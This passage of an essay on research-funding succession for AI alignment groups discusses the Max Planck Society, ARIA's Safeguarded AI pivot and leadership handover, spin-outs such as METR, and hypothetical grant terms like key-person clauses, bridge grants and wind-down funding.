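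The Max Planck Society has also used vacancies to change what a whole institute studies. Its highest body, the Senate, closed two departments of a history institute in Göttingen on the advice of the society's humanities section, as the society announced at the time. The staff of those departments, who had jobs to lose, did not make the final decision. The institute was renamed and began to study how diverse societies hold together. Years later, when three directorships there were vacant, the society moved the institute toward research on inequality, conflict and democracy, according to its *Expanding research on inequality and conflict*.

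This model is attractive for alignment because a successor doesn't inherit a weak agenda by default or have to defend the founder's ideas. A theorist can also work on a hard problem for decades without having to show results every three years. But the society breaks up teams that may be working well, and it can do this because it has steady government money and can recruit eminent scientists from around the world. A small charity that disbanded its team when its founder left would usually disappear.

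### Safeguarded AI's new plan and new director

ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has borrowed much of DARPA's model. Its program directors serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) describes the agency's programs as "designed to outlive their founders." The Safeguarded AI program has tested that description, with a major change of plan in November 2025 and a new director a few months later.

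David Dalrymple, known as davidad, started the program to show that powerful AI could do useful work in critical settings with mathematical guarantees of safety. An AI system might propose a plan for running an energy grid, along with a proof that the plan keeps the risk of failure below a chosen limit. Simpler software that people trusted would check the proof. ARIA planned to fund the mathematical tools, then machine learning research to train AI systems to use them, then practical applications.

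ARIA cancelled the machine learning part before it had properly begun. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that leading AI models had repeatedly turned out more capable than he expected, and that he now thought many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose none of them. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" davidad agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call.

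ARIA ended a large part of the research program remarkably quickly, which saved money that would probably have produced little. The decision depended on a few people who already agreed with one another, and it most clearly hurt the teams that had prepared applications. ARIA might have learned something by asking outside researchers, though davidad would have had to ignore his own assessment to go ahead with that part of the program.

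davidad then became a technical adviser, after almost three years as director, and Ammann took over. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that Ammann had worked on the program since before it began and had effectively been running it alongside davidad. The teams building the mathematical tools kept their contracts, funding and objectives. Teams already working on applications could finish their projects, but ARIA canceled the next round of funding for them.

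Ammann's new plan for *Safeguarded AI* moved the £18 million meant for machine learning to the mathematical tools. The tools would first be used in cybersecurity, where they might prove that important software is free of certain kinds of flaws. Ammann also thought governments had become less likely to agree soon that powerful AI should work only behind a proof checker, so the program would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

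An experienced deputy took over and the founder stayed in a smaller role, much as in the most successful cases in the Bridgespan study. The arrangement also survived changes in ARIA's leadership. Kathleen Fisher became chief executive in February 2026, and the chair, Matt Clifford, resigned in September after taking a job at Anthropic. The UK science minister, McDonald (2026), agreed that Clifford would stay until November 6 but take no part in decisions that could give Anthropic an unfair advantage.

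Safeguarded AI continued even though three of the people who could protect or end it were replaced within a year. It was lucky that Fisher, the new chief executive, had run a DARPA program that used mathematical proofs to secure software, which is close to what Safeguarded AI now does. A chief executive with another background might have been harder to convince.

It's too early to say how well the succession has worked. Ammann has been director for less than a year, and almost all the public information about the handover comes from ARIA itself. The program has outlasted its founder's leadership, but much of the original plan did not. Work on the tools continued, while the machine learning research ended when davidad was still in charge.

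Safeguarded AI is due to finish at the end of 2027. Most of the software will be open source, and Ammann lists its maintenance after that date as an unsolved problem. A project with a fixed end date still needs someone to take over if other people have come to rely on the work.

### Spinning out

A team and its lead can leave their host and form a separate organization, as METR did from ARC and the Centre for the Governance of AI did from Oxford. This works well when the team has a strong reason to exist without the host and still has enough people. Separating protects the team from a host that loses interest, but not from losing its lead.

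A new organization also has to handle its own payroll, accounts, contracts and hiring. For a team of five, one full-time administrator is a fifth of the staff. If a researcher does that work instead, the team loses much of its research capacity and may come to depend on whoever understands its finances.

Independence also makes the group more dependent on its funders. If it relies on a single annual grant, that funder may be able to end its work as easily as a hesitant host could. With three years of money from two funders, the group could probably survive one of them changing its mind.

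### Terms that a funder can offer

Funders can prepare for these problems when they write a grant, which is easier than improvising after somebody resigns. Suppose a funder gives a five-person alignment group $750,000 a year for three years. The agreement might include these hypothetical terms.

| Tool | Term in the agreement |
|---|---|
| Key-person clause | The group tells the funder within two weeks if its lead leaves. Salaries continue during a review. |
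| Rule for replacing the lead | Within 60 days the group proposes a successor, a smaller plan or closure. The funder consults two outsiders and answers within 30 days. |
| Bridge grant | If the host closes the group, the funder pays up to six months of normal costs ($375,000) while members look for a new host. |
| Wind-down money | If the funder ends the grant early, it pays three months of normal costs ($187,500) so that the group can finish experiments and publish what it learned. |
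| Fiscal sponsorship | A named charity agrees in advance to receive the money and employ the staff if the group leaves its host. |

A key-person clause names the people a funder is relying on and sets out what happens if they leave. Investors use similar clauses to stop a fund from making new investments after its main managers leave. In research, a clause that stopped all payments would be harmful, because losing one person would also end five salaries. The clause above starts a review instead. It also gives the group a reason to name a deputy, since the review will go faster if the funder already knows who would take over.

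A research grant usually goes to an institution but names a principal investigator, the researcher responsible for the work. When that person leaves, the institution may want to appoint a replacement and keep the money, while the investigator may want to take it with them. The grant agreement should specify who decides. It may be best to fund whoever will do the work, which could be the remaining team, the departing investigator or both.

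Money doesn't help a research group if its host won't let the group use it, as happened when Oxford's faculty froze hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute. A grant that could move to another institution would have strengthened the researchers' position, though they would still have had to agree to leave.

Bridge funding covers a short gap. The hypothetical group's six months of bridge money would have helped Abram Demski and his colleagues when they left MIRI without funding in 2024, but they went a little over two years without a shared employer. Supporting five people for that long at the same rate would have cost $1.5 million. Before paying that much, a funder should ask whether it wants to support the group permanently.

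Several groups could share one reserve. If a funder supports ten groups like this, and each has a 10% chance of losing its host in a given year, the funder should expect to pay for about one bridge grant a year. It doesn't need to set aside $3.75 million for all ten. The reserve could still run out if several groups lost their hosts for the same reason, for example if several AI companies cut their safety teams in the same year.

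A gradual end to funding can give a group time to find other support. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds engineering research centers for about ten years and reduces the funding in the last two, according to the ERC Association's *Graduation and Sustainability Strategies*. The guide advises centers to start planning by the third year. The ERC Association's *Life after NSF* recommends asking for permanent support between the fourth and sixth years, while people are still excited about the center. It cites a 2010 survey of 31 former NSF centers, which found that more than 80% were still operating, though most had less money and fewer staff.

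Alignment groups should expect worse odds than the engineering centers, which belonged to universities, had companies among their sponsors, and had ten-year grants, which are very long by alignment's standards. The advice about timing still applies. A group with a three-year grant should probably start looking for its next funder in the first year, when it may have few results to show. A longer grant would partly avoid this problem, but the funder would have to wait longer before it could change its mind.

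ARIA used a simple form of wind-down funding when it let Safeguarded AI's application teams finish their projects, and it considered extending a few of the best. This costs more than ending the projects immediately, but it makes researchers less afraid to accept money from a funder that often changes direction.

Fiscal sponsorship is most useful when a group arranges it before needing it. Supporters of the former MIRI researchers founded AFFINE only after the team had lost its employer. If the team had already had an agreement with a charity, the charity could have started paying salaries within weeks of receiving a grant. Sponsors normally charge a share of the money they handle. They also have legal control over it, so a group that relies on one sponsor has another key partner that could withdraw its support.
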